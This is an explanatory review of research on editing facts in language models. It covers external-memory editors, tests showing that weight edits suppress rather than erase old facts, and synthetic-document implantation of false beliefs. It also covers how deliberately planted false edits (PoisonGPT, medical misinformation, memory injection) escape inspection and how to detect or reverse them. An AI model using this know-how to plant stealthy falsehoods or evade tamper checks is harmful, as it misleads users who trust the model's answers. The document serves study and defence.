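MeLLo's successors also store edits as text and leave the model's weights alone. Liu and colleagues compared several of them with ROME and MEMIT on MQuAKE-2002, using Llama 3 8B. ROME and MEMIT had chain-of-thought prompts:

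| Editor | One item's edits: multi-hop | One item's edits: hop-wise | All edits: multi-hop | All edits: hop-wise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 15.3 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| MEMIT | 18.0 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| MeLLo | 36.6 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 7.3 |
| DeepEdit | 40.2 | 12.4 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| PokeMQA | 48.2 | 33.6 | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| IRAKE | 65.3 | 46.3 | 55.2 | 44.8 |

PokeMQA, Gu and colleagues' editor, uses a separately trained classifier to decide whether a stored edit applies, so the model doesn't have to check for conflicts itself. IRAKE, Liu and colleagues' editor, addresses a different problem, which they call edit skipping. In one of their examples, a stored edit places Los Angeles in Asia, but PokeMQA missed it because its smaller question was about which state Los Angeles is in. IRAKE searches for relevant edits before it breaks up the question, then uses them to phrase the smaller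 questions. This makes it slower, at 14.6 seconds per item with all edits in memory, compared with 5.4 for PokeMQA.

Wu and colleagues got higher scores with Reason-KE, which puts the edits in the prompt and trains the model to reason about which ones are relevant before it answers. When the prompt contained only relevant edits, Qwen2.5 7B trained this way correctly answered 97.0% of two-hop questions and 95.6% of four-hop questions. ROME scored 12.0% and 5.5% on the same model.

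These results come from the original 3,000-item sample. Wu and colleagues trained on MQuAKE's larger counterfactual set, which they say doesn't overlap with the sample. But *DeepEdit* describes the sample as a random subset of MQuAKE, so it's worth checking for shared items before relying on the scores.

The test is also much easier when the prompt contains no irrelevant facts. Wu and colleagues trained another version of the model to answer without reasoning. It scored 92.0% when every supplied fact was relevant, but 38.4% when the prompt also included up to four irrelevant facts. Reason-KE's score fell less, from 93.8% to 87.5%.

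None of this improves an edit to the weights. When MeLLo or IRAKE supplies the fact that Sunak is prime minister, the model's weights still encode Boris Johnson as prime minister, and the model will return to that answer if someone removes the stored sentence. These methods' high scores, like the results of "Imagine that" prompts on RippleEdits, are evidence only of what a model can infer from a fact it has just read. A model edited with ROME has to retrieve the fact from its weights. Adding an external memory to that model might correct its answer about the prime minister's wife, but it wouldn't undo any collateral falsehoods the edit had caused.

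Gu and colleagues warn that systems that store edits as text are extremely vulnerable to memory injection, in which an attacker adds false facts to the store.

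## Tests of whether the new fact has replaced the old one

An edited model that names Rishi Sunak as prime minister may still name Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife. This may be because the edit never removed the old fact and only made the new answer more probable when someone asks directly. Researchers have tested this by negating the prompt, asking the model whether the new fact is true, adding text that might bring back the old answer, and switching off part of the edited weights.

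### Prompts with "not"

If an edit has replaced Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue with English, the model shouldn't complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine locate-then-edit methods this way on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100.

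They also ran the experiment in reverse, editing the model to complete "is not" with "English" and then testing both forms. The score is how often the model gives exactly the new object. It should be high when the edit and the test have the same form, and low when they differ. These are MEMIT's results on Llama 3:

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
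| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

Liu and colleagues infer that edits work as shortcuts that link "Darrieux" to "English" and bypass the words in between. They compare editing to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a little meaningless noise makes the classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Editing methods also search for a small change that produces a chosen output, without requiring the change to reflect meaning.

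The design of ROME and MEMIT supports part of this. They key an edit to the subject's name, so the edited layer makes the same change there whether "is" or "is not" follows, and only later computation can make the outputs differ. The reversed edits are even less surprising, since the search for the value uses "English" as the target output rather than as a wrong answer.

However, the experiment includes no baseline scores for unedited models on negated prompts. If an unedited model completes "is not" with "French", it already mishandled negation before the edit, so the edit didn't cause the problem. This is a real possibility because Qin and colleagues found that a statement and its negation can have very similar gradients.

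The last row of the table is also a problem for the inference. The paper claims that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets, but on Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 gave the new object after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time, depending on the editor. A looser measure does show a problem there, because after MEMIT edits the new object was still more probable than the old one on 80.3% of the negated prompts, even though the old object would now complete them correctly.

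The negation results are good evidence that edits don't teach a model when to withhold the new object, but weaker evidence that editing caused the failure, since the model may already have handled negated prompts poorly before the edit.

### Judging the new fact true or false

Liu and colleagues' other test avoids negation. They turned each edit into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the edited model to answer "True" or "False" from its own knowledge. MEMIT again illustrates the results:

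| Dataset | Llama 3: efficacy | Llama 3: judged true | Qwen2.5: efficacy | Qwen2.5: judged true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 64.6 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
| zsRE | 95.4 | 64.4 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 14.9 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 13.6 |

On CounterFact, the edited Qwen model completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new object, but labeled only 37.3% of the completed sentences true. This inconsistency is more telling than the failures on "not" because the model only has to label as true a sentence that it would generate itself.

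The exact figures need some caution because Liu and colleagues dropped only some of the statements that the model judged true before the edit. They dropped a statement if the model also judged it true afterwards, but kept it and counted it as a failure if the model then judged it false. For example, if a model accepted 10 of 100 statements before the edits, and afterwards accepted 8 of those 10 and 60 of the other 90, its score would be 60 out of 92, or 65.2%. Dropping all 10 would give 60 out of 90, or 66.7%. The bias is small in this example but grows with the number of statements that switch from true to false.

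The score also covers only statements of new facts, so a model that answered "True" to everything would get 100. Something like this may have happened with EMMET, a relative of MEMIT. On Qwen2.5, EMMET had an efficacy of 38.2 on MQuAKE, but the model judged 74.1% of the new facts true. Asking about the old fact too would be useful, because a model that had replaced it should reject it.

Another possible cause is general damage from 2,000 edits, which could impair a model's judgment of statements without affecting its simpler completions. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 judged 76.5% of the CounterFact statements true, more than with MEMIT, but Qwen2.5 judged only 31.2% true. The test therefore shows that high efficacy doesn't guarantee that a model will endorse the new fact, but it doesn't show how much of the gap a single edit would produce.

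### Contexts that bring back the old answer

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what they call superficial editing, in which an edit works on the usual prompt but fails when other text comes first. After an edit that changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, Llama 3 8B completes "The President of the United States is" correctly, but it returns to the old answer if the prompt begins with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

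They used three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object's name repeated several times, and a question that states the old fact. Two measures record how often the old answer returns:

- OM is the share of prompts on which the edited model outputs the old object.
- OP is the share on which it rates the old object as more probable than the new one, even if it outputs something else.

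Lower is better for both. Here are the results for Llama 3 8B with edits from CounterFact, rounded to whole percentages. Each kind of prefix has its own set of edits, so the ordinary locality scores (Loc.) vary too:

| Editor | Summary: Loc. | OM | OP | Repetition: Loc. | OM | OP | Question: Loc. | OM | OP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 52 | 49 | 52 | 44 | 31 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 31 |
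| MEND | 48 | 35 | 40 | 51 | 34 | 38 | 40 | 34 | 38 |
| ROME | 85 | 55 | 58 | 85 | 62 | 64 | 83 | 38 | 38 |
| r-ROME | 87 | 55 | 57 | 89 | 64 | 68 | 85 | 40 | 40 |
| MEMIT | 86 | 53 | 55 | 87 | 40 | 42 | 83 | 37 | 37 |
| PMET | 90 | 70 | 72 | 92 | 67 | 72 | 88 | 39 | 42 |
| AlphaEdit | 89 | 73 | 74 | 92 | 68 | 72 | 88 | 35 | 36 |

r-ROME is a corrected implementation of ROME. Every editor scored at least 94.9 on efficacy, so the usual test of the edited fact would have revealed almost nothing.

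With the first two prefixes, PMET and AlphaEdit have the highest locality and also return to the old answer most often. Fine-tuning and MEND do the most damage to neighboring facts and return to the old answer least often. An edit that does little damage to other facts may also do little damage to the old one. Seven editors are too few to establish this, and the pattern mostly disappears with the question prefix, but these results are no reason to treat high locality as a sign that the old fact is gone.

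Xie and colleagues built the test from facts that the model knew. They edited these facts with ROME and kept only the prompts that brought back the old answer, then did the same with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results. The percentages therefore don't measure how often edits revert in general. AlphaEdit's 73% is its failure rate for prompts where at least one other editor had already failed, and the rate for all edits is unknown. But the selection can't explain why AlphaEdit did worse than ROME and MEMIT on the first two prefixes, because the prompts weren't chosen using AlphaEdit's failures.

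The larger Qwen2.5 14B did no better on its own set of prompts. When a Wikipedia summary was placed before the prompt, the model returned to the old answer on 74% of prompts after MEMIT edits and 73% after AlphaEdit edits.

### Late attention heads and the old object

To find out how a prefix brings back the old answer, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on the plain prompt and again with the prefix, then copied a single hidden state from the second run into the first. Copying the state at the subject's last token made the new answer less probable, mostly in the earlier layers, while copying the state at the end of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one, mostly in the later layers.

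The early effect suggests that the prefix weakens the edit. In roughly layers 5 to 15, information about the new object built up more slowly at the subject's last token with the prefix. The old object still ranked below the new one at that position, so the old answer didn't come from there. The slower buildup fits ROME's leakage formula, since a prefix also changes the subject's key.

The late effect comes from attention. Xie and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into token probabilities as if it were the model's final hidden state. They found that MLPs tended to lower the probability of the old object, while some attention heads in later layers raised it.

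In Llama 3 edited with ROME, removing these heads lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised that of the new answer from 16.5% to 20.7%, so the old answer was still more probable on average. The figures for MEMIT were similar.

Xie and colleagues then broke down each head's output matrix into directions and looked for those that encode the old object. For one head in layer 31, they combined the 10% of directions that most raised the old object's probability and decoded the result. The old object was among the top five tokens in 73.5% of cases and the new object in 1.5%. Selecting directions this way partly explains the difference.

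They interpret these heads as supplying the model's original knowledge. The heads may instead copy the old object from the prefix. The repeated names and the questions always contain it, and a Wikipedia summary almost always will. A control with unedited facts would help separate the two explanations. If repeating "German" several times made an unedited model say that Darrieux's mother tongue is German, the reversions would be weaker evidence that the old fact had survived the edit.

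A second experiment is less open to this objection. Xie and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget some information, then used an optimization program to find text strings that made it answer again. These strings needn't contain the answer. Removing the directions they had identified in the late heads lowered the answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. However, the experiment used only 50 prompts, and training a model to forget is different from giving it a new fact.

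### One mask for thousands of edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* offers evidence that doesn't depend on putting the old object in the prompt. It uses a mask, a grid with a one or a zero for each weight in an edited matrix Ŵ. Multiplying each weight by its entry keeps the weights marked one and removes those marked zero. The same mask has to work for every edit.

Training starts with 3,000 edits from CounterFact. For each one, the program loads the edited matrix, applies the shared mask, and adjusts only the mask to reduce

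loss = β × KL + max(0, share removed − limit) + max(0, δ − log(P(o) / P(o*))).

The first term, scaled by β, keeps the masked model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. The second penalizes a mask that removes too many weights. The third applies until the old object o is more probable than the new object o* by a margin that depends on δ.

The test used 1,700 other edits, or 1,000 for MEMIT. Before masking, the edited models preferred the old object in at most 7.2% of cases. The next table shows how often they preferred it with the mask, and how often the most probable answer was again the unedited model's:

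| Editor and model | Weights removed | Old object preferred, training edits | Old object preferred, new edits | Original top answer, new edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
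| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

The paper summarizes this as reversing 80% of the training edits and over 70% of the new ones, which slightly overstates the two Qwen results. For MEMIT, the mask covers only one of the edited layers.

The mask does little harm in most cases. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Editing GPT-2 XL with ROME raised its perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. But on Llama 3.2 edited with MEMIT, the mask raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5, compared with 9.5 for the unedited model.

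In a further experiment, the mask was active while ROME made its edits. ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The paper concludes that the masked weights are necessary for edits to succeed.

### Did the edit suppress the old fact?

The mask's results suggest that edits suppress the old fact rather than erase it. The mask is the same for every edit, so it can't hold the answers to 1,700 facts that it never saw in training. If removing some weights makes "French" the most probable answer again, the information that pointed to French must still be in the model.

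*One Mask to Rule Them All* attributes the suppression to over-attention. Applying the mask removed the surge in attention's contribution to the new object, while later MLPs behaved much as they had in the unedited model. The high probability of the edited answers also fits this explanation. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original objects an average probability of 4.5%, and after ROME edits it gave the new objects 86.6%, far more than needed to outweigh the old fact.

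Other explanations could account for part of the result. A zero in the mask removes the whole weight, not just the edit's change to it. If a weight was 3.0 and the edit changed it to 3.2, the mask sets it to 0 rather than back to 3.0, so masking does not restore the original model. The mask may just reduce the edited layer's influence, so that other layers, which ROME did not change, determine the answer. In that case, the old fact would still have survived, but without any special mechanism that all edits share.

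The shared positions might also follow from ROME's formula. The change to the weight in row i and column j is

Λ_i × (C⁻¹k*)_j,

where C is the same for every edit. If the general components that Park and colleagues described in subjects' keys make the same entries of C⁻¹k* large for most subjects, the same columns will carry much of every edit, whatever happens later in the attention layers.

The mask could also have learned which objects are usually the old ones, instead of how to remove edits in general. Its training explicitly rewards the old object, and the training and test edits share the same ten relations. Both sets also have few distinct old objects, with 236 in training and 204 in the test. CounterFact limits this shortcut because "French" can be the old object in one edit and the new one in another. A test on relations absent from training would better distinguish the two explanations.

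The blocking experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that an edit needs the blocked weights, since 38% of the edits succeeded despite the block. ROME also spreads its change over the whole matrix by a fixed formula that doesn't adjust for blocked weights, so a method designed to avoid them might succeed where ROME failed.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) also found that attention in the middle and later layers mainly promotes the new object. But in their analysis, attention and MLPs work together to suppress the old one, so attention may not be the whole explanation. The evidence that the old fact survives is stronger than the evidence for any particular account of how the edit suppresses it.

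### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

If weight edits leave the old fact in place, other methods might replace it more thoroughly. Slocum and colleagues compared three methods by belief depth, which they assessed by whether a model uses the new fact in related tasks (generality), maintains it when challenged (robustness), and represents it internally like a true statement.

They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B:

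| Kind of falsehood | Example | Conflict with what the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the training data ends | Golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | With reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | With technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | With basic science |

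For each fact, Slocum and colleagues had a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. The first method put the fact in a system prompt (instructions that the model reads before a conversation). Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 of these prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one. For the second method, AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence edits.

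The third was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). A language model plans many types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then writes and revises documents that take the false fact for granted. The target model trains on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. Every synthetic document begins with a short tag, which the target model doesn't learn to predict. When trained without the tag and the web documents, the model brought up the implanted fact too often in answers to unrelated questions, which is also a locality failure.

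### How the three methods compared

AlphaEdit did badly on generality, often implanting one aspect of a fact or one of its consequences but not a coherent belief. The system prompts and SDF both did well, except on egregious facts. Models that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F applied this when discussing safety rules for commercial kitchens, and even when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last.

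In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false fact over four turns of conversation. Models given the false fact in a system prompt often gave in, while SDF models mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to convince Claude of it. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. They tried four ways of lengthening its reasoning, but none consistently weakened the false beliefs.

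Egregiously false facts were the exception. An SDF model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. By the behavioral standard, this belief is inconsistent because it depends on how the question is phrased.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of weight edits, because the amount of evidence differed as well as the method. AlphaEdit received a list of sentences, while SDF trained the model on tens of thousands of documents. AlphaEdit's developers also designed it for single facts, not detailed stories. Its poor performance is still consistent with the results on reversion, chained questions and true-or-false judgments.

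The scores for events after the training data ends are also hard to interpret. The real events were surprising, and the false versions said they hadn't happened, so the unedited model often favored the false version already. The scores also leave out refusals. When asked directly about these events, the model declined to answer about half the time before SDF and 20% of the time after it.

SDF generalized less well in follow-up work. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of their answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behavior on other tasks. These documents concerned contested subjects rather than a single fact such as an oven temperature, so the results don't contradict the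 earlier ones, but they suggest that training on documents isn't enough by itself to produce a deep belief. How well SDF would work on current frontier models is uncertain, although Slocum and colleagues found that it worked at least as well on larger models as on smaller ones.

### Mistakes in both directions

High scores can lead a tester to overrate a shallow edit. On the CounterFact edits that Xie and colleagues tested with a Wikipedia summary, AlphaEdit scored 100 for efficacy and 89 for locality, which most papers would count as a success. A model's hidden states can also mislead a tester. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to those states, to tell true statements from false ones. For most facts implanted by system prompt, the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, even though the same models often abandoned the claim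 when challenged.

The opposite mistake is to take an implanted falsehood for ordinary knowledge. To see whether any probe could tell the two apart, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B. They also included 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. Without the true implanted facts, the probe could have learned to recognize implanted facts of any kind.

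The probe caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed every SDF falsehood about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the SDF falsehoods that the probe caught, because one feature the probe relied on seemed to track how normal a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

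Reversion tests and masks don't solve this problem, because they test whether the old answer can be recovered. If a falsehood is about an event that wasn't in the model's training data, there is no old answer to recover.

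## Finding deliberate false edits

Someone who inspects a downloaded model for tampering usually doesn't know which fact to test or what the original answer was. What they can find out depends on whether they have a trusted copy of the original model, only the suspect model's weights, or only its outputs and activations. Researchers have tested methods for all three cases, but much of the evidence comes from single edits made with ROME.

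### Demonstrated attacks and the checks they passed

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, argue that editing methods suit attackers because they need little compute and are easy to obtain, effective and stealthy. Their evidence of stealth is largely that most of these methods have high specificity scores. On this reading, the standard locality score measures how well an edit hides, though imperfectly, because it leaves out most questions about the edited subject. A user who runs only that kind of test will miss damage to the answers to those questions.

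They also point to sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a modified model with a description that nobody verifies. A model advertised as better at summarizing news could really be better at it and still contain a few planted falsehoods. A user who notices one will probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake. People who only read text that someone else produced with the model are the most exposed, because they may not know a model was involved.

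Youssef and colleagues answer several objections. One is that editing damages a model too much to be useful to an attacker. They reply that corrected versions of ROME avoid the worst collapses. Another is that unedited models already produce misinformation. They reply that many checks look for systematic patterns of error, which one planted fact doesn't create. The objection that most people use proprietary models is harder to dismiss. They answer that journalists and privacy-conscious organizations often run open models, and that an employee could edit a proprietary one. The malicious uses they cite are research demonstrations, which show that such uses are possible but not how often they happen.

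In *PoisonGPT* (2023), the best-known demonstration, Huynh and Hardouin describe using ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of EleutherAI, GPT-J's developer. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, differed from the original's by 0.1%.

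That result is weak evidence that the model was otherwise normal, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space travel. According to the AI Incident Database, Huynh later called the model "essentially the same as the original model, modulo the moon landing fact". This is doubtful, because other ROME edits to GPT-J badly damaged the model's answers to other questions about the edited subject. Huynh and Hardouin also had a commercial interest, because their company was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from.

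In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical claims into four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. One edit changed insulin from a treatment for high blood sugar to a treatment for low blood sugar. They used ROME's rank-one formula to edit a single matrix, about 1.1% of the weights, and tested the method on 1,025 false claims. The edited models also gave the false answers to reworded prompts, but their perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same.

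Han and colleagues conclude that a model absorbs a false claim into its wider knowledge and can reason with it. Their main evidence is that text about related matters became more similar to the false claim after the edit. That could also happen without any reasoning, if the edit made the new object too prominent whenever the subject came up. A doctor checked 50 test items and found 47 consistent with the intended false claim.

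Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, tested three kinds of malicious edit: false facts, biased statements and unsafe content. They then gave the edited models four general exams. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with ROME:

| | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | Open questions (NaturalQuestions) | Math (GSM8K) | Textual inference (NLI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before editing | 62.2 | 33.0 | 99.6 | 85.2 |
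| False facts | 61.1 | 31.9 | 99.6 | 83.9 |
| Biased statements | 62.0 | 35.9 | 99.6 | 85.4 |
| Unsafe content | 61.8 | 33.5 | 99.6 | 84.6 |

The math score looks far too high for this model, so that column is weak evidence. The other scores barely changed, and some rose.

Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that malicious edits are hard to detect, but their own locality test found many side effects. With false facts inserted into the same model, ROME's locality was only 41.7 and MEMIT's was 36.8, so answers to more than half of the supposedly unaffected questions changed. The exams and the locality test may have used different edits, but the contrast fits earlier evidence that general exam scores barely move even when a closer test reveals changes. Questions about related facts may easily expose an edit that is hard to find with BoolQ, if the inspector knows which facts to ask about.

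### Why random questions miss a narrow edit

Suppose there are a million questions someone might ask a model, and a malicious edit changes the answers to 30 of them. If an inspector picks 1,000 at random, the chance of including at least one affected question is

1 − (1 − 30/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 3%.

The inspector would need about 100,000 questions to have a 95% chance of finding a false edit, assuming they recognize every false answer they see. If they notice only half, they would need twice as many.

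An inspector can do much better by guessing the topic. For example, a hospital that wants to use a model to check prescriptions might test it only on questions about drugs. If there are 10,000 such questions, including all 30 that the edit affects, testing 1,000 at random will find the edit about 95% of the time. If the edit is about something else, this test will always miss it. Spreading the 1,000 questions evenly over ten topics of this size, one of which contains the edit, gives about a 26% chance of finding it.

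An edit with poor locality is easier to find. If the edit spills over and makes the model answer 3,000 of the million questions falsely instead of 30, then 1,000 random questions will catch it about 95% of the time. Honest editors want better locality, but it also makes deliberate false edits harder to find.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has counted the questions that a typical malicious edit affects. In a real example, Han and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B with false statements they had written, related to questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. On those questions, the edited model gave a different answer from the original 36.0% of the time. A changed answer isn't necessarily wrong, but a test aimed at the edited topics clearly detected the edits. An inspector without a list of the edits could only approximate such a test.

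### With a trusted original

If the inspector has a trusted copy of the original model, the simplest check is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file almost certainly gives a different hash. Han and colleagues propose comparing the hash of a downloaded model with that of the official version. Someone who did this with PoisonGPT would have found that its hash didn't match that of EleutherAI's file.

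A mismatch shows that something changed but not what, since legitimate fine-tuning changes the hash, and so does storing the same weights at lower precision. The check is most useful when a model is supposed to be an exact copy. It can't rule out tampering in the supposedly improved news summarizer from Youssef and colleagues' scenario, because that model is expected to differ from the original. Han and colleagues also suggest keeping a permanent record of every update to a model. They acknowledge that nobody has extensively validated these safeguards in large real-world deployments.

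Huynh and Hardouin want developers to prove cryptographically which data and code produced a model. They point out that an outsider can't easily check this by retraining, because randomness in the hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the exact weights. Such a proof would rule out a secret ROME edit after training, but someone would still have to examine the training data to rule out false documents in it.

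An inspector who also has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect model's weights. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, call it trivial to determine whether a model has changed when the original weights are available. The difference can also reveal how someone edited the model. A ROME edit changes one matrix, and the difference has rank one, as the method's formula implies. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, show that the difference from a MEMIT batch generally has a rank equal to the number of edits, so the inspector can count them.

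Sun and colleagues also recover the edited subjects. In ROME's formula, the weight change ΔW is a column vector Λ times the row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where k* is the subject's key and C describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Multiplying by C undoes the distortion:

ΔW × C = Λ(k*)ᵀ.

Multiplying ΔW by C gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the subject's key. In the earlier made-up example, k* = (1, 1) and C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The rows of ΔW are multiples of (0.01, 1), and multiplying by C turns them into multiples of the key, (1, 1).

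To identify the edited subject from the recovered key, the inspector runs the original model on a list of candidate subjects, computes a key for each and ranks the candidates by how closely their keys match the recovered one. For a single edit, the score is the absolute cosine similarity between the two keys. For a batch, it is the share of the candidate key's length that lies in the space spanned by the recovered keys. With Llama 3 8B and CounterFact, this method found over 99% of the edited subjects.

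The next step is to find the relation. Sun and colleagues assume that an edit makes the model unusually certain on the edited prompt. They measure uncertainty by the entropy H of the model's next-token predictions, and score each candidate prompt by

(H before − H after) / (H after + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the entropy falls from 3.0 to 0.1 on one prompt and from 3.0 to 2.0 on another, the scores are 29 and 0.5. The recovered prompts had a semantic similarity of 88% to the real ones, which is not the same as getting 88% of them right. One likely difficulty is that an edit can also make the model give the new object on other questions about the subject, and entropy may fall there too. Once the inspector has the prompt, they can ask the original model for the old object and the suspect model for the new one.

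The method works only if the list of candidates contains the right subject and relation, and the inspector knows which editing method was used and with what settings. It also needs C, although Sun and colleagues report that this requirement can be relaxed. They studied the technique as a privacy attack, in which someone recovers personal information that a developer tried to edit out. Using it to find malicious edits is an inference from that work, but the calculation is the same.

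They also created a defense for developers, which adds decoys to the update so that the ranking points to the wrong subjects. A malicious editor could presumably use decoys too, to hide which facts changed, but the weights would still differ from the original.

Ordinary fine-tuning could also hide an edit. If someone edits a fact and then fine-tunes the whole model, the total change no longer has a low rank, and the edit is mixed with everything else. Legitimate fine-tuning could also be mistaken for an edit, because LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, produces low-rank changes too.

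An edit isn't necessarily malicious either. Developers can use editing to plant ownership fingerprints, which are unusual prompts with fixed answers that later help them prove a model is theirs. An inspector has to find out what an edit makes the model say before calling it tampering. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) compares ways of planting fingerprints and reports that methods like AlphaEdit concentrate a fingerprint in relatively few weights, which makes it more vulnerable to later changes to the model. In one case, setting 40% of a Qwen model's weights to zero left another method's fingerprints working only 7.6% of the time.

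### With only the suspect weights

An inspector who doesn't have the original weights can't subtract them from the edited ones to isolate the change. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed EditScope, which recovers the new object from the edited matrix without a list of possible facts.

EditScope works by training a model to read edited matrices. Youssef and colleagues made many edits whose new objects they knew. They inserted one edited matrix at a time into the model, fed the model the same five meaningless tokens every time, and trained one layer to output that edit's new object. Since the input never changed, the matrix was the only clue to the answer. They trained on 600 matrices from 20 relations, then tested the method on other edits from the same relations and on edits from 11 relations it had not seen:

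| Model | ROME: familiar relations | ROME: new relations | r-ROME: familiar relations | r-ROME: new relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 94.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy mainly to the edits overfitting, which makes the new object far too probable. The method was only slightly less accurate on a second dataset with longer objects.

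Knowing the new object makes targeted testing much easier. If EditScope outputs "Yuri Gagarin", the inspector can focus on questions that a cosmonaut's name could plausibly answer, which are a tiny fraction of the million questions in the earlier example.

However, this setup is easier than a real inspection. The training matrices were edits of the same original model, so making them required access to that model. An inspector who has only the suspect model would need to make practice edits on top of the unknown edit, and the results above don't show whether this works. Every matrix tested also contained an edit. EditScope has learned to output an object, so it would presumably output one for an unedited matrix too. Its output can help identify an edit but isn't enough to establish that one exists.

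Youssef and colleagues also found a way to undo edits without training. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. The researchers reasoned that an edit strong enough to make the new object so probable should be among the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J but only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit seemed to be spread over several large pieces.

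To reverse an edit, they removed the k largest pieces and kept the rest. The following table shows the results for 310 ROME edits, using the value of k that worked best for each model. The KL divergence compares the model's predictions on these facts with those of the unedited model:

| Model | Pieces removed | Original answer restored | New object still given | KL before reversal | KL after reversal |
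| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 6.04 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 8.99 | 1.62 |

Mao and colleagues describe edits to the weights as difficult to revert without the original model. These results show that edits made with ROME, at least, can often be reverted without it. The results also fit the evidence from the reversing mask that an edit suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

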